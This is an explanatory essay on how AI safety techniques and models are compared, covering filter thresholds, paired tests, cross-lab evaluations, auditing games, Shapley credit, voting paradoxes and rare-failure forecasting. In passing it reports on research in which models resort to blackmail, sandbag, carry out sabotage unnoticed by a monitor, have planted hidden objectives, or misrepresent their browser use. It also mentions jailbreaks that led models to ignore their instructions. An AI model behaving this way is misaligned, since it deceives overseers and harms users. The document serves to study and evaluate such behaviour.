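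One solution is to compare techniques at the same rate of one kind of error, such as blocking harmless requests. Many filters give each request a danger score and block those above a threshold, which the operator can adjust. Say filter A blocks 95% of harmful requests and 8% of harmless ones, while filter B blocks 90% and 2%. If the operator makes B stricter until it also blocks 8% of harmless requests, and it then blocks 97% of harmful ones, B is the better filter at that rate. This avoids having to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, as Artificial Analysis must for its index.

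Matching two filters on the share of harmless requests they block doesn't always show which is better. Filter A might do better when both block 1% of harmless requests, and filter B when both block 8%. The choice then depends on how many needless refusals users will tolerate. Safety training is harder to match than a filter because it has no threshold to adjust, so researchers would have to train several versions of the model at different strengths.

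### Counting failures item by item

Even when the conditions are equal, researchers need to decide whether a difference in results is larger than chance would produce. Suppose they send the same 400 harmful requests to a model with technique A and to a copy with technique B. A fails on 20 (5%) and B on 12 (3%).

If the two sets of results came from separate samples of requests, the standard error of the 2-point gap would be

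√(0.05 × 0.95/400 + 0.03 × 0.97/400) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 points. Two equally good techniques would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence for B.

But the requests were the same, and the researchers can look at them one by one:

| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 10 | 10 |
| A passes | 2 | 378 |

Both techniques fail on 10 requests and pass on 378. Those 388 don't help to separate them. Of the 12 on which they differ, A alone fails on 10 and B alone on 2. If the techniques were equally good, each of the 12 would be as likely to go against A as against B, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is

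*p* = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66)/2¹² = 158/4,096 ≈ 0.04.

This is the exact paired test, also called the exact McNemar test. It gives noticeably stronger evidence for B from the same 800 answers because it excludes the requests that were easy or hard for both.

The totals of 20 and 12 failures aren't enough to calculate *p*, because it also depends on how many failures the techniques share. If they shared only 2, A alone would fail on 18 items and B alone on 10, and *p* would be about 0.18. This is another reason to publish results for each item.

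The calculation assumes that the 12 requests are independent. If 8 of A's 10 failures are rewordings of one request, the evidence is much weaker than it looks. The test also counts every failure equally, but B would be a poor choice if its 2 failures were instructions for a nerve agent and A's 10 were rude poems.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Some models do well on a benchmark because their developers happened to train them on similar tasks. To make comparisons fairer, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same further training on each benchmark's task before testing it.

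Zhang and colleagues tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. When they tested the models as released, different benchmarks often ranked them differently. After the same preparation, the rankings agreed much more closely, and a single factor accounted for most of the differences in scores. The method measures what they call a model's potential, how well it can do a task once it has learned what the task involves.

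For most safety tests, a model's potential after further training is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose one chatbot refuses 60% of harmful requests and another 95%, and after identical training in refusal both reach 97%. That result would interest a company that wants a model to train for itself, but it wouldn't help someone choosing between the chatbots as released, because the extra training removes the difference made by the developers' own safety work. The closer agreement between rankings is also less useful for safety if it reflects general ability, since the rankings then won't show which models behave well.

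The method suits tests of dangerous knowledge better. Preparing every model for the question format in the same way, under controlled conditions, would make it easier to tell whether a low WMDP score reflects ignorance or refusal. It would also better reflect the real risk from open-weight models, since their users can train them.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cross-evaluation

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also included its own models for comparison. Both relaxed some of the filters outside their models to let the tests run, so the results apply to the models rather than to finished systems.

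*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were, overall, as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent praise for a rival's models, so the finding about o3 and o4-mini deserves some weight. But neither company claimed that its comparison was precise, and differences between their set-ups could change the results.

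| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's reasoning mode | Off in the automated audits | On in most tests |
| Source of the scenarios | Some built around Claude's known faults | Some found by attacking OpenAI's models |
| Automatic scoring | By a Claude model, usually without knowing which model it was scoring | More errors on Claude's answers in one jailbreak test |

When a company reuses scenarios it developed for its own models, the other company's models tend to look better. In one OpenAI test, people had found conversations that led particular OpenAI models to ignore their standing instructions, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. The Claude models did best, but OpenAI pointed out that they may have weaknesses nobody had searched for. Anthropic's test of whether models would resort to blackmail was biased the other way, because Anthropic designed it with Claude's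 faults in mind. Anthropic also had to modify the scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so their blackmail rates of 9% and 1% aren't comparable with the other models' rates.

Scoring errors can create a gap between models, as OpenAI's jailbreak test shows. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's researchers read the answers, they attributed most of the difference to mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away tenants with babies or disabilities without admitting it. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4's answer, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants and told the landlord to apply them to everyone.

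Anthropic's software affected the results too. Bowman and colleagues used a text-only format built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of conversations. The software also didn't keep the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. These problems could make OpenAI's models look safer in a sabotage test, where a model has to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, because a confused model is less likely to succeed. The Claude models succeeded significantly more often, and Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how well each model could work with their tools.

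OpenAI took the results as support for reasoning as a safety technique, since its reasoning models did better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But o3, a reasoning model, may differ from GPT-4o in other ways too. Claude offers a fairer comparison, because testers can switch reasoning on and off in the same model. The results for Claude were mixed. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on in OpenAI's tests for scheming, and the Claude models resisted better with it off in one jailbreak test. Reasoning may well help on average, but the cross-evaluation doesn't establish that.

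The companies have discussed a second round. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on a possible agreement, and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* relayed the terms. A legally binding contract would give each company access to the other's commercial models and forbid it to keep the other's data. Mint described the talks as continuing, but Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, published two days after other coverage, reported that the companies had dropped the deal at the contracts stage. Ehsan's article appeared on an investing site, so its account needs confirmation. None of these reports describes a signed agreement or new results.

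ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal models, training data and monitoring systems. They could then check many of the conditions that outsiders usually have to take on trust, such as the data and tuning behind a safety technique. But the agreements cover only OpenAI. To compare its techniques with another company's, the same evaluators would need similar access there and permission to publish both sets of results together.

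## Can unlike approaches be ranked on one scale?

Comparing two filters is fairly simple under equal conditions. But a developer deciding how to spend its safety budget may have to choose between a better filter, more safety training, an interpretability tool and unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers usually score each on a different measure.

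### Why the usual measures don't compare

Suppose a developer receives these four results:

| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Harmful answers fall from 20% of test requests to 5% |
| Output filter | Blocks 95% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones |
| Unlearning | Score on a four-option test of weapons knowledge falls from 70% to 30% |
| Interpretability tool | Auditors who use it find a planted flaw in 8 of 10 models |

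Ranking the techniques by percentage would be meaningless, because each result is a percentage of something different. Training removed 75% of the harmful answers, and the filter blocked 95%. Unlearning removed 89% of the model's lead over random guessing (40 of the 45 points it had scored above the 25% expected by chance), and the auditors found 80% of the flaws.

The training result depends on which requests the researchers sent and what they counted as harmful. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which examines whether one family of training methods strengthens or weakens bad behaviour, specifies both for each experiment with a set of prompts and an indicator that is 1 if an answer shows the bad behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The filter's 95% covers only harmful answers that the model has already written. The unlearning result concerns what a model knows, which may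 matter little if the same facts are easy to find online. The interpretability tool prevents harm only once somebody fixes the flaw it helped to find.

### Auditing games

Researchers can compare techniques by using them for the same task. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, the flaw was a concealed reward-hacking objective, and three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

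Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each in four models. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from fictional documents that described it. The researchers then trained one model in each pair not to confess with a weaker method, and the other with a stronger one.

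The agent could always chat with the model, and in most experiments it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses about the flaw, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The agent had 16 runs on each model, which makes 896 runs for each tool. Some of the results were:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model (the target continues raw text) | 58.0% |
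| User sampling with a helper model (the target writes the user's next message) | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model (the auditor writes the start of the target's answer) | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of those three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (altering internal activity to make the target more honest) | 22.3% |

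The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent, and without it the tools made almost no difference. On average, tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that use only its answers. But a tool that does worse on average can still help find a particular flaw. One model had a planted scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features that people can label.

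The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. The tools' average success rate was 51.3% on models trained with documents and the weaker method of discouraging confession, but 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger method. In that harder group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Each score also reflects how well the agent used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When the agent examined a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions and missed the flaw. The tools might rank differently if a more capable agent or a person used them.

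Every model in AuditBench had a planted flaw, so the scores don't penalise a tool that raises false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models alongside ones trained to sandbag, which means hiding abilities during a test. The human auditors couldn't reliably tell them apart. Methods that relied on the models' answers did poorly. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity showed more promise, although the opposing team found ways to confuse them. This is roughly the reverse of the order in AuditBench, but one team of auditors and a handful of models aren't enough to establish a general ranking.

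The most useful method in that game was to train a model briefly on a correct answer to the test. This restored the hidden abilities of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method would therefore rank higher for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

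Researchers plant flaws so that they know the right answer, which they rarely do when flaws arise on their own. It is unclear whether planting them makes the auditor's job easier or harder.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small part of a model's internal activity in a way researchers can read, whereas a natural flaw might be more spread out. But Taylor and colleagues point out that sandbagging may be better hidden when a model is deliberately trained to do it than when it arises by accident. If a model sandbagged without such training, its written reasoning might show this, though the model might also adapt to resist the auditors.

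The way a flaw was planted can also favour one kind of tool. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with planted biases and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and how well an auditing agent did using only the model's answers. Researchers who happen to plant flaws that models talk about will therefore make such auditing look effective.

Llama 3.3 also had quirks before anyone planted any. AuditBench counts only the planted behaviour, so an agent that found one of these real flaws would get no credit.

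A ranking based on planted flaws is still worth having because the alternative is often no measurement. But it applies only to flaws like those tested, and nobody knows how closely those resemble the flaws of future models. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. A tool that helps with all of these models is a safer choice than one with a higher average that comes entirely from the easiest group.

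### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a different common task to compare interpretability methods with prompting and further training. The task was steering, which means making a model bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers tested each method on 500 concepts with two of Google's Gemma 2 models. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer about the bridge that ignored the user's question scored 0.

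They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a passage. The detection score below is the chance that a method gives a higher rating to a passage that contains the concept than to one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of further training) | 0.615 | not tested |
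| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means (average activity with the concept minus average without) | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier of internal activity) | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked far better for steering than using a sparse autoencoder. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but nearly the worst for steering. For the nine methods scored on both tasks, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.33, so which method looks best depends largely on the task.

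A method's rank can also depend on how well researchers apply it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) chose and labelled the autoencoder's features using Stack Exchange posts that people had tagged by topic. With these features, steering by sparse autoencoder came close to LoRA but remained behind prompting. Prompting's own score also rose on these topics, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so easier concepts may explain part of the autoencoder's gain. They probably don't explain all of it, because the autoencoder also nearly caught up with prompting at including the concept.

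Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has a natural advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. Someone who wants an answer about the Golden Gate Bridge should use a prompt, whatever the source of its advantage. But an auditor often doesn't know what to ask for, and AxBench doesn't test whether a method can reveal an unknown flaw. AuditBench comes closer to testing this, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average there too.

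### Sharing credit between layers

Developers often use several techniques together, so another approach is to measure how much each contributes to the combined result. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of test requests with no safeguards, 2% with safety training, 1% with a filter and 0.5% with both. The reduction that each technique achieves depends on which the developer adds first:

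| Order | Reduction from training | Reduction from filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training first | 8 points (10% to 2%) | 1.5 points (2% to 0.5%) |
| Filter first | 0.5 points (1% to 0.5%) | 9 points (10% to 1%) |
| Average | 4.25 points | 5.25 points |

A paper on safety training could truthfully claim a reduction of 8 points, and a paper on the filter could claim 9, although together they remove only 9.5. The averages in the last row are Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, and they add up to exactly 9.5. For *n* techniques, the Shapley value of technique *i* is

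φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* runs over every set of the other techniques, |*S*| is the number of techniques in it, and *v* is the reduction in failures that a set achieves. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the value to divide credit among language models that work together, explains that the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

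The same paper lists four conditions that only this rule satisfies. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable techniques get equal credit, a technique that never changes the result gets none, and if someone combines two scoring problems, a technique's credit is the sum of its credit in each. These conditions are reasonable, and they allow an interpretability tool to earn credit for improving another technique. If the tool does nothing alone but helps the developer improve the training, so that failures fall to 1% instead of 2%, the tool earns 0.5 points and training earns 8.5.

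However, the average is appropriate only if every order matters equally. A developer that has already trained its model needs to know the 1.5 points the filter would add, not the average of 5.25. Percentage points must also be the right unit. If we instead measure the factor by which each approach reduces failures, training's is 5 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, while the filter's is 10 when first and 4 when second. Averaging on that scale (using logarithms, so that the shares still add up) reduces training's share of the credit from 45% to 38%.

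The techniques with the highest Shapley values don't necessarily make the best combination. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) found this when it used Shapley values to choose which jailbreaks to include in a safety pipeline, and the same can happen with safeguards. Say a developer is choosing two safeguards from training and two nearly identical filters. Either filter alone cuts failures from 10% to 1%, and adding the other doesn't help. Training alone cuts failures to 4%, and training with either filter cuts them to 0.5%. The Shapley values are about 3.6 percentage points for each filter and 2.3 for training, but choosing the two filters would leave failures at 1%, twice the rate with training and one filter.

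Testers also have to measure every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each new technique. Four techniques need 16 measurements and ten need 1,024. With those measurements, a developer choosing safeguards can directly compare the combinations within its budget, including how many harmless requests each one refuses. Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit afterwards, for example when a funder wants to know which research programme contributed most.

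### Adding up different hazards

A third approach is to score systems on several hazards and combine the results into a weighted total. Suppose agent A is safe in 98% of prompt-injection tests but only 40% of reward-hacking tests, because its developer concentrated on filtering out hidden instructions. Agent B, whose developer trained it not to cheat, is safe in 80% and 96%. If *w* is the weight on injection, the totals are

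A: 98*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 + 58*w*

B: 80*w* + 96(1 − *w*) = 96 − 16*w*.

With equal weights, B leads by 88 to 69. The totals are equal when 74*w* = 56, so A leads only if injection has more than about 76% of the weight. The test results can't determine the right weight, just as they can't determine the weight between refusal and over-refusal.

The weights also mean little apart from the tests used. If the testers switched to stronger injection attacks, A might fall to 90% and B to 40%. A would then lead whenever injection had more than about 53% of the weight. Someone who gave injection 60% of the weight would prefer B on the old test and A on the new one, even though neither the agents nor that person's concern about injection had changed.

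### Ranking by votes, and Arrow's theorem

Using ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of units. Each test ranks the models, as a voter ranks candidates, and the benchmark has to combine the rankings. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes averaging as the unspoken default in benchmarks and proposes voting rules as alternatives.

Voting has problems of its own, as an example from Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, illustrates. Nine tests rank three models, and then a fourth model, W, joins:

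| Number of tests | Order before (best first) | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

A common rule ranks models by how often they beat the others. In one example with nine tests, models X and Y tie with 10 wins each and Z has 7. Adding a fourth model, W, gives Y nine more wins but X only six, so Y takes the lead even though the order of X, Y and Z on each test hasn't changed. Deciding each pair by majority doesn't solve the problem. X beats Y on six of the nine tests, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five, so every model loses to another and none ranks first.

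The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks with at least three models and three tests, no rule based only on rankings can meet all four of these conditions: it accepts any combination of rankings, it ranks one model above another whenever every test does, no single test determines the result, and the order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two. In the example, adding W broke the last condition.

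Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found both problems in HELM's published results for 57 academic subjects. They searched for sets of three measures of accuracy and efficiency that produced circular verdicts, and found some in 51 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding a model reversed the order of two others. The problems are therefore easy to produce with real data, but these counts don't measure how often they occur in published leaderboards.

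Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to weighted totals, which use scores as well as ranks. Comparing A and B is therefore a problem of weights and units, and two agents couldn't produce a circle anyway. But Zhang and Hardt found a related weakness in totals. In seven benchmarks that average scores, they searched for the mixture of random errors in the answer keys that would change the ranking most. Such errors shrink the differences between models on a test without favouring any model, which has the same effect as giving the test less weight. The more the tests in a benchmark disagreed about the order of models, the more they could change the final ranking (a correlation of 0.96). They could reverse the order of 54% of all pairs of models in the varied OpenLLM benchmark, compared with 11% in the more uniform GLUE. The pattern was weaker in 11 benchmarks that combine ranks.

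These benchmarks mostly measure ability, and the search was for the worst case. But Desai and colleagues found that safety tests are even less consistent with one another than ability tests are, so a total score across many hazards is probably at least as fragile.

Some sets of rankings can be combined without trouble. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority verdicts can't form a cycle if the models can be placed on a line where each measure has a best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it. Chatbots might be lined up from most cautious to most permissive, for example. A refusal test would rank the most cautious highest, an over-refusal test the most permissive, and a test of general usefulness one somewhere in between. In HELM's results, this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that the researchers tried. Testers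 could check for it before they publish a ranking, though there is no obvious line of this kind for injection, reward hacking and chemical misuse.

### Profiles and decisions

Testers can avoid choosing weights by publishing a profile, with a separate result for each hazard. A profile of A and B shows that A is better at resisting hidden instructions and B is far less likely to cheat, while totals of 69 and 88 show neither difference. Readers can also apply their own weights to the separate results, which they couldn't recover from a total. If one system is better on every hazard, they don't need weights to rank the two.

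Profiles can be too long to use, since few buyers will study 17 results for each of 20 models. *Metritocracy* (2025) looks for a small set of measures that represents a larger one. If a large enough group of the original measures agrees on a result, such as placing a model near the top, the smaller set should reflect it. This shortens the profile but doesn't determine how to weigh the remaining measures.

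A more serious objection is that buyers and regulators still have to choose. A company will install one agent, and a regulator must either allow a release or block it. If the testers don't publish weights, buyers and regulators will apply their own, perhaps without noticing, and they may know less about the hazards than the testers do.

Buyers can base the weights on how they will use the system. Suppose a company expects its agent to meet 10 injection attempts and 200 opportunities to cheat each month, and estimates that a successful injection costs £10,000 and an act of cheating £10. If the test rates held in use, A would cost the company £2,000 a month from injection and £1,200 from cheating. B would cost it £20,000 and £80, so the company should choose A. Another company, whose agent reads only the company's own code and meets almost no injection attempts, would need different weights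 and should choose B.

A regulator can't tailor its decision to each user in this way, but it can set a minimum score for each hazard. If the minimum is 75% on both tests, B passes and A fails, however well A resists injection. If it is 90%, neither passes. Choosing the minimum is still a value judgement, but outsiders can see and challenge it.

Testers who want to give an overall score can publish it alongside the profile, with the weights they used and the weighting at which the ranking changes. If buyers know that B leads unless injection gets more than 76% of the weight, they can judge whether the ranking applies to them.

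## What can tests show about rare or hidden failures?

Requiring a minimum score protects people only against failures that the test can reveal. A system that fails once in a million uses will almost certainly pass a test of a few thousand items. A system that recognises that it is being tested may also behave differently than it does in ordinary use. In both cases, a system with a good score could still cause serious harm, and two systems with equal scores may not be equally safe.

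### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of requests, and a tester sends it *n* independent requests of the same kind. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open, at the usual 95% level, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

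*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below shows how many failures a day would still be possible if people used the system 100 million times a day.

| Tests with no failure | Failure rates ruled out | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 1 in 33 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | above 1 in 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | above 1 in 330,000 | 300 |
| 3 million | above 1 in a million | 100 |

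A system that fails on average once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing all of 10,000 tests, but it would fail about 100 times a day if people used it 100 million times a day.

Small tests leave much more uncertainty. For example, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with safeguards in 129 prompt-injection scenarios, but this result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of such scenarios.

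Test results with no failures are also a poor basis for ranking systems. If system A fails once in 20,000 uses and system B once in 20 million, A has a 61% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. A tester who saw no failures from either would call the systems equal, although A fails 1,000 times as often. Smaller differences are even harder to detect. If A fails twice in a million uses and B fails once, each system needs about 12 million tests for the expected difference between their failure counts to reach twice its standard error.

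### When the tests don't resemble use

The rule assumes that the test requests come from the same mix as real ones. If a tester sends 10,000 requests in English and sees no failures, but 2% of real requests are in Welsh and the system fails on one in 20 of those, its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. That is more than three times the upper limit the rule gives, and running more tests in English would not reveal it.

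Rewordings add little here too. With 100 requests, each reworded 100 times, the bound may be closer to 3/100 than to 3/10,000.

People who want a system to fail choose their requests deliberately. Adaptive tests can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach, but they don't show how often those failures will happen in use.

### Aircraft and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same problem with software in aircraft and other machines that lives depend on. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their interest began with requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

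Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered two possible ways to reduce the testing needed. Reliability growth models predict how reliable software will become from how failures get rarer as programmers fix bugs, but Butler and Finelli found that these models still needed far too much testing. Alternatively, separate teams could write several versions of a program, so that if one failed, another could still work. That works well if the versions fail independently, but nobody could run enough tests to show that they do.

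AI developers who combine safeguards face the same difficulty. If each of two filters misses 1 harmful answer in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 in a million. But if the second filter misses a tenth of the harmful answers that get past the first, perhaps because the developer trained both on similar examples, both will miss 1 in 10,000. Testing each filter separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

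Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that engineers are more often unable to demonstrate very high reliability than unable to achieve it. A program may be as safe as its makers claim even if testing cannot prove it.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were safe enough. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that they were no worse. Some comparisons in the report would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

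A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that this treats the car as if its mileage were all anyone knew about it. Nobody would build such a car without many precautions, and these give engineers some confidence before it drives. The contributor accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence after a clean record depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

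Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails once in a million uses, and think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000. If it passes 10,000 tests without failing, they can be almost certain that the lower rate is right, since a system with the higher rate would very probably have failed. But if the alternative is once in 100,000, the same test results raise their confidence only from 90% to 91%, so nearly all of that confidence has to come from something other than the tests.

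Testing a chatbot is much cheaper than driving a car, so a developer can afford a million test requests. But someone has to judge the answers, and if a model does it, its false alarms could far outnumber the real failures. Developers replace their models every few months, and a clean record with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one.

### Extrapolating from small tests

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a request it usually refuses may draw a harmful answer one time in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring this chance, which it calls the request's elicitation probability. A tester who runs each request once and records a pass can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 100 from 1 in a billion. Measuring the probability shows how close the model came to failing.

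Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger collection of requests will contain more extreme ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

a pattern suggested by the mathematics of extreme values. They estimate *c* and *k* from the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then calculate *Q* for a larger *n*.

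For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Then −ln *Q* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, it will be 5.18 for one request in 10,000 and 3.89 for one in 100,000. These correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 180 and 1 in 50. A developer could therefore see no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 requests and still predict that a few requests in real use will fail regularly.

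To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For Claude models from 2024, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most extreme ones. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

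Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than judging whole answers. In a smaller experiment with whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

A model can also be risky even if no single request is likely to draw a harmful answer. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, from samples of 1,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

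These errors make it hard to rank systems. Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more effective attacks for a given amount of computing power. The predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100. The method is therefore better at warning that a model has a dangerous rate of rare failures than at ranking two models with similar rates.

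Its longest forecasts also covered only three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to 100 million daily uses spans five. The researchers expect the pattern to continue, but nobody has checked it at that scale. They drew the small and large samples from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users' requests change or attackers adapt.

### Tests drawn from real conversations

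OpenAI has tried to make test requests resemble real ones by taking them from its own users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations between ChatGPT users and an existing model, with identifying details removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A judge model counts the replies that contain misbehavior, which gives a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave once released. After the release, the researchers check the forecast by applying the same judge to real conversations with the new model.

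OpenAI piloted these estimates in the system card for GPT-5.4, the document that reports the model's safety tests. Across several GPT-5 releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it in 7.

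Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The simulation came closer than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 cases, but was no better on average. It came closer in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially.

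The largest error was in predicting how often the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and only a small part to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

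Tests that use realistic requests can still miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate, but that helps only with dangers that show up in old conversations. A new model with new tools may fail in ways that no old conversation would prompt.

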